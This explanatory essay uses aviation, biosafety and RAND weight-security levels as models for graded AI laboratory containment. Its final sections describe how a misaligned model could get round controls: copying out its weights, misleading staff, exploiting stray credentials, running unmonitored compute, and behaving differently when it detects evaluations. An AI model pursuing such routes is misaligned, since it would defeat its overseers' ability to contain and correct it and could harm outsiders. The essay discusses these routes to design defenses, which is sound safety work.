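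### The Boeing 737 MAX

A scheme that sets strictness by harm depends on someone judging the harm correctly. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from this sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

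Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing did so because it assumed that pilots would immediately recognize the movement, counter it with the controls and follow an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions. The guidance gave pilots three seconds to respond, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

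Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer, but it didn't simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. The pilots therefore didn't experience the other effects of a bad sensor. In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crews got alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

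Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond had some support. One flight earlier, a different crew had the same fault on the same Lion Air aircraft, switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and landed safely. But that captain switched the motor back on once before turning it off for good, and the NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

The rating also reduced the analysis Boeing had to do. Indonesia's final accident report, in a passage quoted by AirInsight, explains that a "major" rating didn't require Boeing to trace each component's failures or to work backward from an accident to its possible causes, while "hazardous" and "catastrophic" ratings did. Boeing had already ruled out those two higher ratings, so it didn't have to do the analyses most likely to expose the mistake.

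Boeing then changed MCAS but left its safety assessment largely the same, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review panel included the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. Boeing had written the assessment for Revision C of the software requirements, when MCAS worked only at high speed. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing kept the rating after pilots tried the expanded version in a simulator. It also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, since the crew would correct the aircraft after each.

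The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Their organization had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated that review too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing the checks.

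The NTSB made seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and to redesign systems or training where pilots might not react as assumed. It also wanted the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop proper methods for testing such assumptions, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were for cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

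The panel's 12 main recommendations were broader. Among other things, it advised the FAA to assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, employ enough experienced engineers and encourage manufacturers to make their safety staff independent of the designers. In a supporting recommendation, the panel asked the FAA to examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, in case it is actually catastrophic. An AI laboratory could usefully do the same wherever its containment depends on a person noticing an alert and stopping the model in time.

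### The Nimrod and the paper safety case

Britain has relied more on safety cases. After a fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each offshore operator present a safety case to the regulator instead of following a list of prescribed measures. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) recommended a similar approach for software, starting with an explicit claim about what the system will do and under which conditions. OpenAI now has its own guidelines for safety cases.

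The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft. One of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

Fuel had probably reached a hot air pipe on the Nimrod, a danger that had been present in the design for decades. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise. The safety case took four years and was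 "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave also criticized QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for supporting the work without examining it properly. Having an independent adviser is of little use if the adviser shares everyone else's assumption.

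Haddon-Cave recommended a new, independent authority for military airworthiness, better care of aging aircraft and a stronger safety culture. He also recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that are short, easy to understand, in proportion to the risk and, where possible, written by the people who operate the system. The new name is useful because someone who has to write a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe, and will tend to collect evidence for that conclusion. A risk case at least directs the writer toward what might go wrong. People assessing an AI model that has passed several rounds of testing without an incident will also be tempted to look mainly for evidence that it is safe.

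### What the levels cost, and whether they work

Public figures for the cost of each level are scarce, but the number of objectives gives a rough idea of the work. Moving from Level D to Level C adds 36 objectives, from C to B seven, and from B to A two. The last two steps mainly add independent checking and more thorough tests. The extra test coverage at Level A is very expensive, and studies had not confirmed its benefits by the late 2000s. For IEC 61508, the time needed to gather statistical evidence is easier to calculate, because each level requires ten times as much failure-free running as the one below. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets even the least strict failure rate its level allows, a continuously operating system would have to run without failure for about 34 years at SIL 1 and 34,000 years at SIL 4.

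The best evidence for aviation's approach is its safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits FAA certification with a major role in a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. The record also reflects better engines, training and air traffic control, so it doesn't show how much the software levels contributed. The 737 MAX isn't strong evidence against DO-178C, because MCAS did what its designers had specified and DO-178C mainly checks that software meets its specification.

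In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini considered it reasonable to recommend stricter practices for more critical software, but found little hard evidence that those practices improve the chances of success. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what a system's SIL allows anyone to claim about its reliability. Nobody was recording how often a property that developers had "proved" turned out to be false.

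A development method's good record gives only limited assurance that the next project will succeed. In their earlier paper, they calculated that if a method has succeeded in all its first n projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the observer should still put the chance of failure at one in twelve.

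Requirements have still become stricter. The emergency protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Twenty years later, the proposed design for a new British reactor called for no more than one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini would rather set a looser requirement at the start of a system's life, where society can accept the risk, than claim more safety than the evidence supports.

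## Biosafety levels: containment fitted to an estimated hazard

Biosafety levels are four grades of containment for laboratories that handle microbes. A laboratory picks its level by estimating how much harm an organism could do and how the planned work might let it escape. Much of this practice dates from the 1970s, when biologists began making organisms that nobody had studied. They had no record of failures from which to calculate the risk, so they started with strict containment and relaxed it as evidence came in. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels.

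### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. They most often used *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that a strain carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary pause on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria a type of resistance that their species lacked, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The experimenters' training was also a concern because most were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in managing biological risks, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out.

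Scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead under two principles. Experimenters should plan containment as part of the experiment, and they should match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg and colleagues admitted that these estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

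The statement sorted experiments into four classes. Minimal-risk work needed only the hygiene of a hospital laboratory, such as wearing lab coats and not eating. Low-risk work added restricted access and safety cabinets, which are ventilated enclosures that keep airborne droplets away from the worker. Moderate-risk work also required lower air pressure in the laboratory than in the surrounding rooms, so that air would leak in rather than out. High-risk work required airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste.

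Berg and colleagues assigned DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature to the lowest class. They assigned random fragments of primate DNA to the moderate class, because the fragments might contain hidden viruses that infect people. They also listed experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The participants trusted biological barriers more than walls and filters. If the host bacterium can't survive outside the laboratory, a spill matters much less. But they insisted that anyone relying on a "disarmed" host must first confirm by rigorous testing that it is disarmed.

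The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) holds that some research should not take place under any circumstances, and prohibits federal funding for it. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy replaces rules based on a short list of pathogens with a judgment of what the research could lead to. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), critics said that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

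### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines in 1976. It began to loosen them substantially in December 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments that used K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and reviewed what was known about E. coli K-12, including tests in which volunteers swallowed it. The strain colonized the gut poorly, and the specialists concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic pathogen. In the same year, biologists discovered that stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria can't remove these stretches, so a random animal gene would seldom produce a working protein in them.

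The third kind was a direct test of the feared accident. NIH scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice didn't become infected. The scientists worked under maximum containment because they couldn't assume this result.

Some people thought the evidence did not support the full relaxation. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the Falmouth meeting had mainly addressed epidemics, which left open the risk to laboratory workers. Grading the experiments had also changed what people argued about. *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* describes how disputes moved to whether the measures were proportionate, and later to whether they were affordable or convenient.

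According to Florida State University, current NIH guidelines put a strain of *E. coli* in the lowest risk group only if it lacks a particular surface molecule and carries no active genes for causing disease or colonizing a host. The relaxed rules therefore apply to a well-understood strain, and a laboratory that changes the strain in a relevant way has to assess it again.

### The four levels

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH publish the main US manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. The definitions below follow Iowa State University's *Biosafety Manual* for levels 1 and 2, and Florida State University's *BSL-3 Criteria* and *BSL-4* for levels 3 and 4.

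| Level | Organisms | Example | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood; don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults | *E. coli* K-12 | Handwashing, lab coats, no food or drink |
| BSL-2 | Cause human disease; moderate hazard | West Nile virus | Restricted access; cabinets for work that may splash or create aerosols |
| BSL-3 | May cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | Tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets or similar protection for all infectious material; inward airflow; specially trained staff |
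| BSL-4 | Exotic; often fatal; may spread through the air; no vaccine or treatment | Marburg virus | Sealed suits or sealed cabinets; exit showers; filtered air and treated waste |

The manual is advisory, although CDC recognizes that some people use it as a regulation. Other US rules are binding. *Section II—Biological Risk Assessment*, from the manual's fifth edition, explains that any institution receiving NIH money for recombinant DNA research must follow the NIH guidelines, and that a committee at the institution reviews the experiments. Laboratories must also register with the government before holding any of the most dangerous organisms, which US law calls select agents.

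The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the organism. St. Norbert College's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* lists four criteria: how easily the organism infects, how severe the disease is, how readily it spreads, and the nature of the work. For anthrax, the current manual's *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* recommends BSL-2 for starting a culture from a patient's sample, and BSL-3 for growing large quantities, testing suspicious powders or doing anything likely to put spores into the air.

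The required biosafety level can also depend on whether a vaccine protects the people at risk. Laboratories may handle the Central European form of tick-borne encephalitis virus at BSL-3 if everyone at risk has had the vaccine. The Far Eastern form still requires BSL-4 because nobody has shown that the vaccine works against it.

An AI laboratory can apply the same reasoning to a model and its task. A model summarizing documents without network access may need less containment than the same model attempting a hacking exercise with its safeguards off.

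### Organisms nobody has characterized

When a laboratory knows little about an organism, the manual's general rule is to start with high containment. A virus closely related to a BSL-4 virus is handled at BSL-4 until there is enough laboratory data to justify a lower level. The committee that graded insect-borne viruses put some of them at BSL-3 simply because too few people had worked with them, regardless of what was known about the disease. The fifth edition's risk assessment chapter also warns that an absence of reported infections doesn't mean minimal risk.

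The agent summary statements require a separate assessment for a hybrid virus, rather than giving it the level of its parents, because the combination may behave differently from them. Scientists should use the strictest containment that any of the parents needs while they confirm that the hybrid is weaker. Experimenters have sometimes made an organism more virulent without meaning to. A developer that retrains a model, or connects it to new tools, should be similarly slow to assume that the old assessment still holds.

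The manual lowered its recommended level for West Nile virus from BSL-3 to BSL-2 as the estimated risk fell. By 1980, the committee had counted 15 laboratory infections and attributed one to airborne exposure. Over the past two decades, many more laboratories worked with the virus using better equipment, and scientists published reports of only three further infections, all from sharp objects. The virus had also become established across the US, so an escape would add less to the risk the public already faced. A laboratory moving existing work down to BSL-2 must first consider whether its samples contain anything more dangerous.

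These rules help only if someone realizes that the organism is unfamiliar. Cornish (2025), in *BMBL 6th Edition Updates*, describes a US patient in 2024 who had Lassa fever, a viral disease from West Africa. Nobody suspected it at first, and hospitals sent the patient's samples out for routine testing. Investigators later identified 34 exposed staff in six laboratories and classified 23 of them as high-risk. Nobody is known to have caught the disease, but the laboratories had handled a BSL-4 virus as if it were ordinary blood. Cornish recommends standard precautions for every sample. This supports a reasonably strong minimum level of containment for all AI models, including those that nobody expects to be dangerous.

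### The WHO drops the fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) used to sort organisms into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels. Many people took this to mean that a group 3 organism always needed a level 3 laboratory. The fourth edition of WHO's manual, released in December 2020, dropped this one-to-one match. WHO (2021) argued that controls should depend on the whole context of the work, and that this flexibility would let laboratories make better use of limited money. With COVID-19, for example, people could run a rapid test outside a laboratory, while growing the virus called for much stronger measures.

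Under the new approach, a laboratory estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be, then compares that risk with the level it is prepared to accept. If the risk is too high, the laboratory adds controls and estimates again. If no affordable controls reduce the risk enough, the work shouldn't go ahead. Most work has to meet only a set of core requirements. Some work needs "heightened" measures that address a particular danger, and a very small amount needs maximum containment.

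Suppose a laboratory works with a treatable organism that spreads through the air and infects at low doses. A genetic test on a sample of the dead organism carries very low risk, so the core requirements are enough. Growing less than 50 milliliters is high-risk without further controls, so the laboratory might add a safety cabinet. If the laboratory grows more than 10 liters to infect animals through the air, staff may also need respirators.

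Basing containment on a laboratory's own risk assessment fits the actual danger better than basing it on a number attached to the organism, but it is harder to check. An inspector can measure whether air flows into a BSL-3 room, but to find out whether a laboratory judged its risk correctly, the inspector has to repeat much of the assessment. Where national law doesn't define how much risk is acceptable, the laboratory that wants to do the work also makes that decision.

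### Pirbright, 2007: the drain between two laboratories

On August 3, 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey. The virus is harmless to nearly all people but spreads extremely fast among livestock. Scientists had isolated the strain during a 1967 outbreak, and it was no longer circulating in animals, but laboratories at Pirbright, a few miles from the farm, were using it.

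Two main organizations shared the site. The Institute for Animal Health, a public research body, was using tiny amounts of the strain, while the vaccine company Merial was growing it in thousands of liters. The site held a license for the highest category of animal pathogen. Merial treated its waste with acid, then sent it through underground drains to the institute's plant for a second treatment. The acid didn't reliably kill all the virus, so the drains were effectively part of the containment.

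Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found cracked pipes, tree roots in the drains and unsealed manholes. They concluded that live virus had probably leaked into the soil during July's heavy rain. Trucks from a construction project on the site then probably carried contaminated mud along the road past the first farm. They couldn't prove this route, but they considered escape through the air or on a person much less likely.

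People at Pirbright had known for years that the drains were old. The institute owned them and Merial used them, but the two organizations and the government's agriculture department had not agreed on who should pay for repairs. That department also licensed and inspected the site, and was one of the institute's main customers. A government-commissioned review by Sir Bill Callaghan recommended separating these roles and having HSE do the inspections.

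The disease reached eight premises. Sir Iain Anderson's official review put the cost at £47 million for the government and more than £100 million for the livestock industry, far more than the repairs would have cost.

Each laboratory could have passed an inspection of its own rooms while the pipe between them leaked. An AI laboratory has similar gaps wherever responsibility passes between organizations, such as when an outside company tests a developer's model on a cloud provider's machines. Someone needs to be responsible for each connection and have the budget to fix it.

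### CDC, 2014: bacteria that weren't dead

In June 2014 a scientist in a BSL-3 laboratory at CDC's Atlanta campus was preparing anthrax bacteria for an experiment on identifying microbes faster. The equipment was in BSL-2 laboratories, so the bacteria had to be dead before they left. The scientist treated them with acid, put a sample on a culture plate after ten minutes, and found no growth when checking the plate a day later. The rest of the material, which had stayed in the acid for about 24 hours, went to the BSL-2 laboratories, where staff handled it without protection against live anthrax.

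A week later, on June 13, a colleague found bacteria growing on a plate that had been left in the incubator. CDC began monitoring about 75 staff or giving them antibiotics, and the number rose as the investigation continued. Nobody fell ill. CDC concluded in its July report that exposure to live anthrax was "not impossible" but highly unlikely, because the longer treatment had probably killed most or all of the bacteria.

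The report found that the main cause was the lack of a written study plan reviewed and approved by senior staff. It also found that the scientists had used an unapproved method of killing the bacteria, didn't know the relevant research well enough, and had moved material without confirming that it was dead. They had used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have served the experiment. CDC closed the laboratory and temporarily stopped all transfers of biological material out of its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories.

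The same laboratory had already sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. In 2015 the US military discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for more than a decade, believing that radiation had killed it. GAO, the congressional auditor, examined such cases in 2016 and found 21 from 2003 through 2015, but concluded that nobody knew the true number. The current manual adds that staff preparing anthrax for this type of equipment should filter the liquid after killing the bacteria, to remove any survivors.

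The BSL-3 laboratory's walls and air filters worked throughout, but the test used to clear material to leave ended too soon to detect what it was meant to find. AI laboratories make a similar decision when they move a model from a sealed training environment to internal deployment. If the alignment tests are too short to bring out the behavior the laboratories are worried about, they will weaken the model's containment based on a clean result that doesn't justify it.

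### Costs and missing accident data

Laboratories at the top level, BSL-4, are expensive. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, which the US built to study the most dangerous livestock diseases, cost about $1.25 billion. Boston University finished a laboratory building costing about $200 million in 2008, but lawsuits and safety reviews delayed final approval for BSL-4 work until December 2017. Running costs continue between experiments because the fans, filters and waste treatment have to keep working. Operators seldom publish running costs by level, so it is hard to say how much each step up adds.

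Too much containment can also reduce safety. *Section II—Biological Risk Assessment* warns that unnecessary safeguards add expense with little benefit, and that staff may respond by circumventing them. This is a good reason not to put every model in the strictest environment available. Researchers who can't get their work done will look for exceptions, and a model could use those exceptions too.

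Poor reporting makes it hard to measure whether the levels prevent infections. CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* gives a count of 4,079 laboratory infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978, but acknowledges that many cases went unreported. The International Society for Infectious Diseases' *Guide to Infection Control* (2019) says the current rate is unknown, but cites an estimate of 1 to 5 infections a year per 1,000 US employees.

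Even when a laboratory reports an infection, it often can't explain how it happened. Cornish notes that investigators found no distinct exposure event for about 80 percent of the infections reported before 1978, and that half of those in a 2005 study had no apparent source. Many of these unexplained infections probably came from unnoticed airborne droplets.

Reporting is better for select agents, where it is compulsory. US clinical laboratories filed 103 reports in 2021, covering 551 exposures. All but one of the reports involved work outside a cabinet or similar enclosure. The causes included staff not following their training and doctors not telling the laboratory what they suspected. Most exposures don't lead to illness, and the figures can't give a rate without the number of samples handled.

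AI laboratories ought to do better here, because they can log every command an agent runs, whereas a virus leaves no record of how it got out. But the logs don't help unless somebody reads them, and other laboratories can learn from an incident only if the laboratory where it happened publishes an account.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A pathogen can't plan or look for a way out. The virus escaped from Pirbright through a chance combination of a cracked pipe, heavy rain and passing trucks. Like failure rates for aircraft software, accident rates from biology are therefore weak evidence of how well a barrier would hold against a model that searches for weaknesses.

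A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety for a model that can detect evaluations than it was for polyoma. The virus behaved the same way in the mice whether or not scientists were watching, but such a model may behave better during an evaluation than elsewhere.

The hazard from a given microbe is fairly stable. Microbes mutate, but laboratories can freeze a stock and return to it, and West Nile virus changes little enough from year to year for experience with it to accumulate over decades. A trained model's weights can also stay fixed, but better tools and more computing time can make the same model more capable, and its successor may arrive within months. An AI laboratory that relaxes containment after a year without incidents may be relying on evidence about models it no longer uses.

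Biologists can also work with a weakened or harmless organism, an option that AI laboratories mostly lack. The Asilomar participants relied above all on hosts too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and CDC's scientists could have used a harmless strain of anthrax. An AI laboratory can sometimes use a weaker model to check its test equipment, but it can't learn what its strongest model can do that way. Safety training is the closest equivalent to weakening the host, but testers often deliberately remove or bypass its effects.

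The Asilomar rule of starting strict and relaxing later still makes sense for AI, arguably more so because there is less experience to draw on. Containment for K-12 and West Nile virus loosened as researchers learned more about them, but AI containment can't be expected to mostly loosen over time, because each new generation of models can undo the case for relaxing it.

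## Security levels for model weights: protection defined by the attacker it stops

RAND, a US research organization, designed a graded scheme for AI laboratories, which have otherwise had to borrow from schemes that engineers and biologists developed for other hazards. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) divides attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and defines five Security Levels (SLs) by the class of attacker each should stop.

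The scheme covers only theft of the weights. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and without paying to train it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By 2024, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

### Five attackers, five levels

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, lists the resources that RAND assigns to each class.

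| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000; several days | Multifactor login, access controls, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000; several weeks | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million; several months; about 10 people | Narrow software interfaces to the weights; two independent layers of security |
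| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million; a year; about 100 people | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion; several years; about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND's team interviewed about 30 experts, including government security staff and people from leading AI companies. It listed 38 attack routes in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. If a route scored above 1 for a class, the defenses against it generally went into the level meant to stop that class. Eight routes looked infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. The resulting lists contain more than 160 measures,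 and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

The evidence is weakest for the top levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mainly on the details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The definitions also become more cautious, from an SL4 system that "can likely thwart" its attackers to an SL5 system that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. Nevo and colleagues add that their ratings may underestimate states, whose operations seldom become public.

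The ratings also date from 2024. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make poorly funded attackers more dangerous, much as a capable model could lower the score of an attack under the Common Criteria. The measures listed for SL3 in 2024 might not stop a criminal group today. Because the level is defined by the attacker, the list of measures can change while the definition stays the same.

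In their RAND report, Nevo and colleagues offered the lists as guidance and left others to decide which models need which level. A laboratory therefore still needs a rule, from its own policy or from the law, for when each level applies.

### Work on Level 5

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 "currently not possible". Laboratories sell access to their models over the internet, and standard products couldn't protect a connected system from a determined state. Some of the necessary hardware didn't exist, and changing how companies build data centers could take years. A laboratory would probably also need help from national security agencies.

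The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to shorten that wait. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, covers only the parts that take years to prepare.

Their design puts training and internal deployment on a network with no outside connections. Within it, smaller "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only tested and cryptographically signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if every other defense fails. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take about six months.

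The draft acknowledges that current AI chips lack some of the protections it calls for, that nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a skilled attacker, and that private companies may not be able to vet staff as thoroughly as a government can.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility for running a finished model. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The conclusion is much more optimistic than RAND's in 2024, but it doesn't solve the problem for training, where researchers keep changing the software.

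Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to training methods and design know-how, and identifies 44 attack routes. Limits on outgoing data can't stop someone from passing on an idea in conversation.

### Claims without outside checks

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compared what four companies said about their security in August 2025. Only Google DeepMind named a RAND level, SL2, which Stein-Perlman found credible but too low for its models. Anthropic claimed to stop organized criminals but excluded many insiders from that claim, and OpenAI gave no substantive details. xAI claimed to stop any non-state thief, which Stein-Perlman called "very implausible". These are one critic's judgments from public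 documents, but the companies had given outsiders little other evidence.

Excluding insiders matters because RAND put them in the same class as criminal syndicates. An outside criminal who takes over an employee's account has that employee's access, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is probably vulnerable to many outsiders too. Such a company hasn't reached SL3, even if its security is good.

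No outside body appears to have published a check of whether any laboratory meets a particular RAND level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. An auditor would also need a firmer standard than RAND's lists, which Nevo and colleagues did not intend as a compliance regime. Work on such a standard has begun. NIST (2026) included the SL5 draft and a "RAND SL3 Standard" in the program of a July workshop, and its staff are drafting guidance on data center security.

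### When the attacker is the model

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider. They expect defenses against such a model to overlap substantially with defenses against states, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

A model doesn't fit neatly into any of RAND's attacker classes, because the classes combine skill, money, time and access on one scale. A model might have the skill of a state's hackers and the access of a junior employee, but be unable to carry a disk out of the building. A thousand copies would match the top class in numbers but lack the infrastructure a state has built over decades. A laboratory that picks one security level for its model will therefore overprotect against some routes of attack and underprotect against others. It would do better to assess each route separately.

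Some of these attack routes don't apply to a model, which can't climb a fence or pick up a chip's radio emissions from the next room. Bribery and extortion are less likely but still possible, since a model talks to staff and could mislead them. Other routes are easier for a model than for an outsider. An agent may come across a carelessly stored password or a wrong setting while doing its assigned work. If it writes much of the laboratory's code, it is also in effect one of the laboratory's software suppliers.

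RAND's ratings are estimates of the chance that a single operation succeeds, so the number of copies also matters. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in a thousand independent runs. The actual chance may be lower because copies of one model tend to try the same things, but a laboratory may run a model far more than a thousand times during training and testing.

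A laboratory can't block everything an agent tries to do, the way it can block an outsider's attempts. But an agent doesn't need to read its model's weight files to do its work, so the laboratory can block its access to them without making it less useful.

| Measure | Against theft by outsiders | Against harmful actions by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions, short-lived credentials | Strong | Strong |
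| Network with no outside connections | Strong | Strong for bystanders; weaker for systems on the same network |
| Approval by two people for sensitive operations | Strong | Strong, if both understand the request |
| Separate enclave and data limit for weights | Strong | Stops the model copying itself out, but little else |
| Screening of incoming data | Some | Helps against planted instructions |
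| Guards, shielded rooms, staff vetting | Strong | Little |
| Encryption of weights during use | Strong | Little |
| Monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning | Some | Strong, if someone can intervene in time |
| Tests of the model's intent | None | Useful, if the model doesn't detect them |

The limit on outgoing data works against theft because weights are enormous, but it does little to stop a model in a connected sandbox from sending a harmful request to somebody else's server. Such a request may be only 10 kilobytes, which would take less than a tenth of a second to send at 1 megabit per second. In the 2026 British incident, the agents harmed outsiders without taking any weights.

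A model could also do damage without sending anything out. Dean describes "partial subversion", in which an AI gains control of enough of the laboratory's computers to run work that nobody monitors. Defenses at the boundary wouldn't detect this. In addition to security against theft by people and AI systems, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tools that detect agents misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

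The SL5 draft allows AI agents to run experiments whose code hasn't had a full human review, outside the weight enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights without holding up research. Containing the agents then depends on those machines and the isolated network around them, so the laboratory has to test both against the agents as thoroughly as it tests the enclaves against thieves.

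A measure against theft could occasionally weaken containment. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to save bandwidth. A monitor outside the enclave would then see only the answers. The laboratory could run the monitor inside, but it would have to plan for this when designing the enclave, because the monitor adds software close to the weights.

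### What the top levels would cost

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Under the proposal, the US government would own them, after testing the technology in small pilots that run models but don't train them. Dean forecast that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to take a leading laboratory from SL3 to SL5. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, retrofitting security tends to cost more than building it in from the start. That is a reason to decide early, while companies are still building so many data centers.

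There don't seem to be any reliable figures for how much research would slow, but the SL5 draft describes some of the burden. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there needs testing and signing first. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make training one model across several sites impractical. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at leading US companies could interact with weights in late 2024.

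The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used on ordinary corporate networks may not keep up with the volume of data in AI data centers. Halting a system to contain an incident wastes expensive computing time, which gives operators a reason to hesitate.

People who want SL5 soon point out that a laboratory can't undo a theft, and that it can't add secure buildings and chips at short notice. Nevo argues that companies will invest too little on their own because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft. Stein-Perlman is most concerned about models that greatly speed up AI research. If rivals can steal such a model immediately, its developer can't slow down for safety without the risk of being overtaken.

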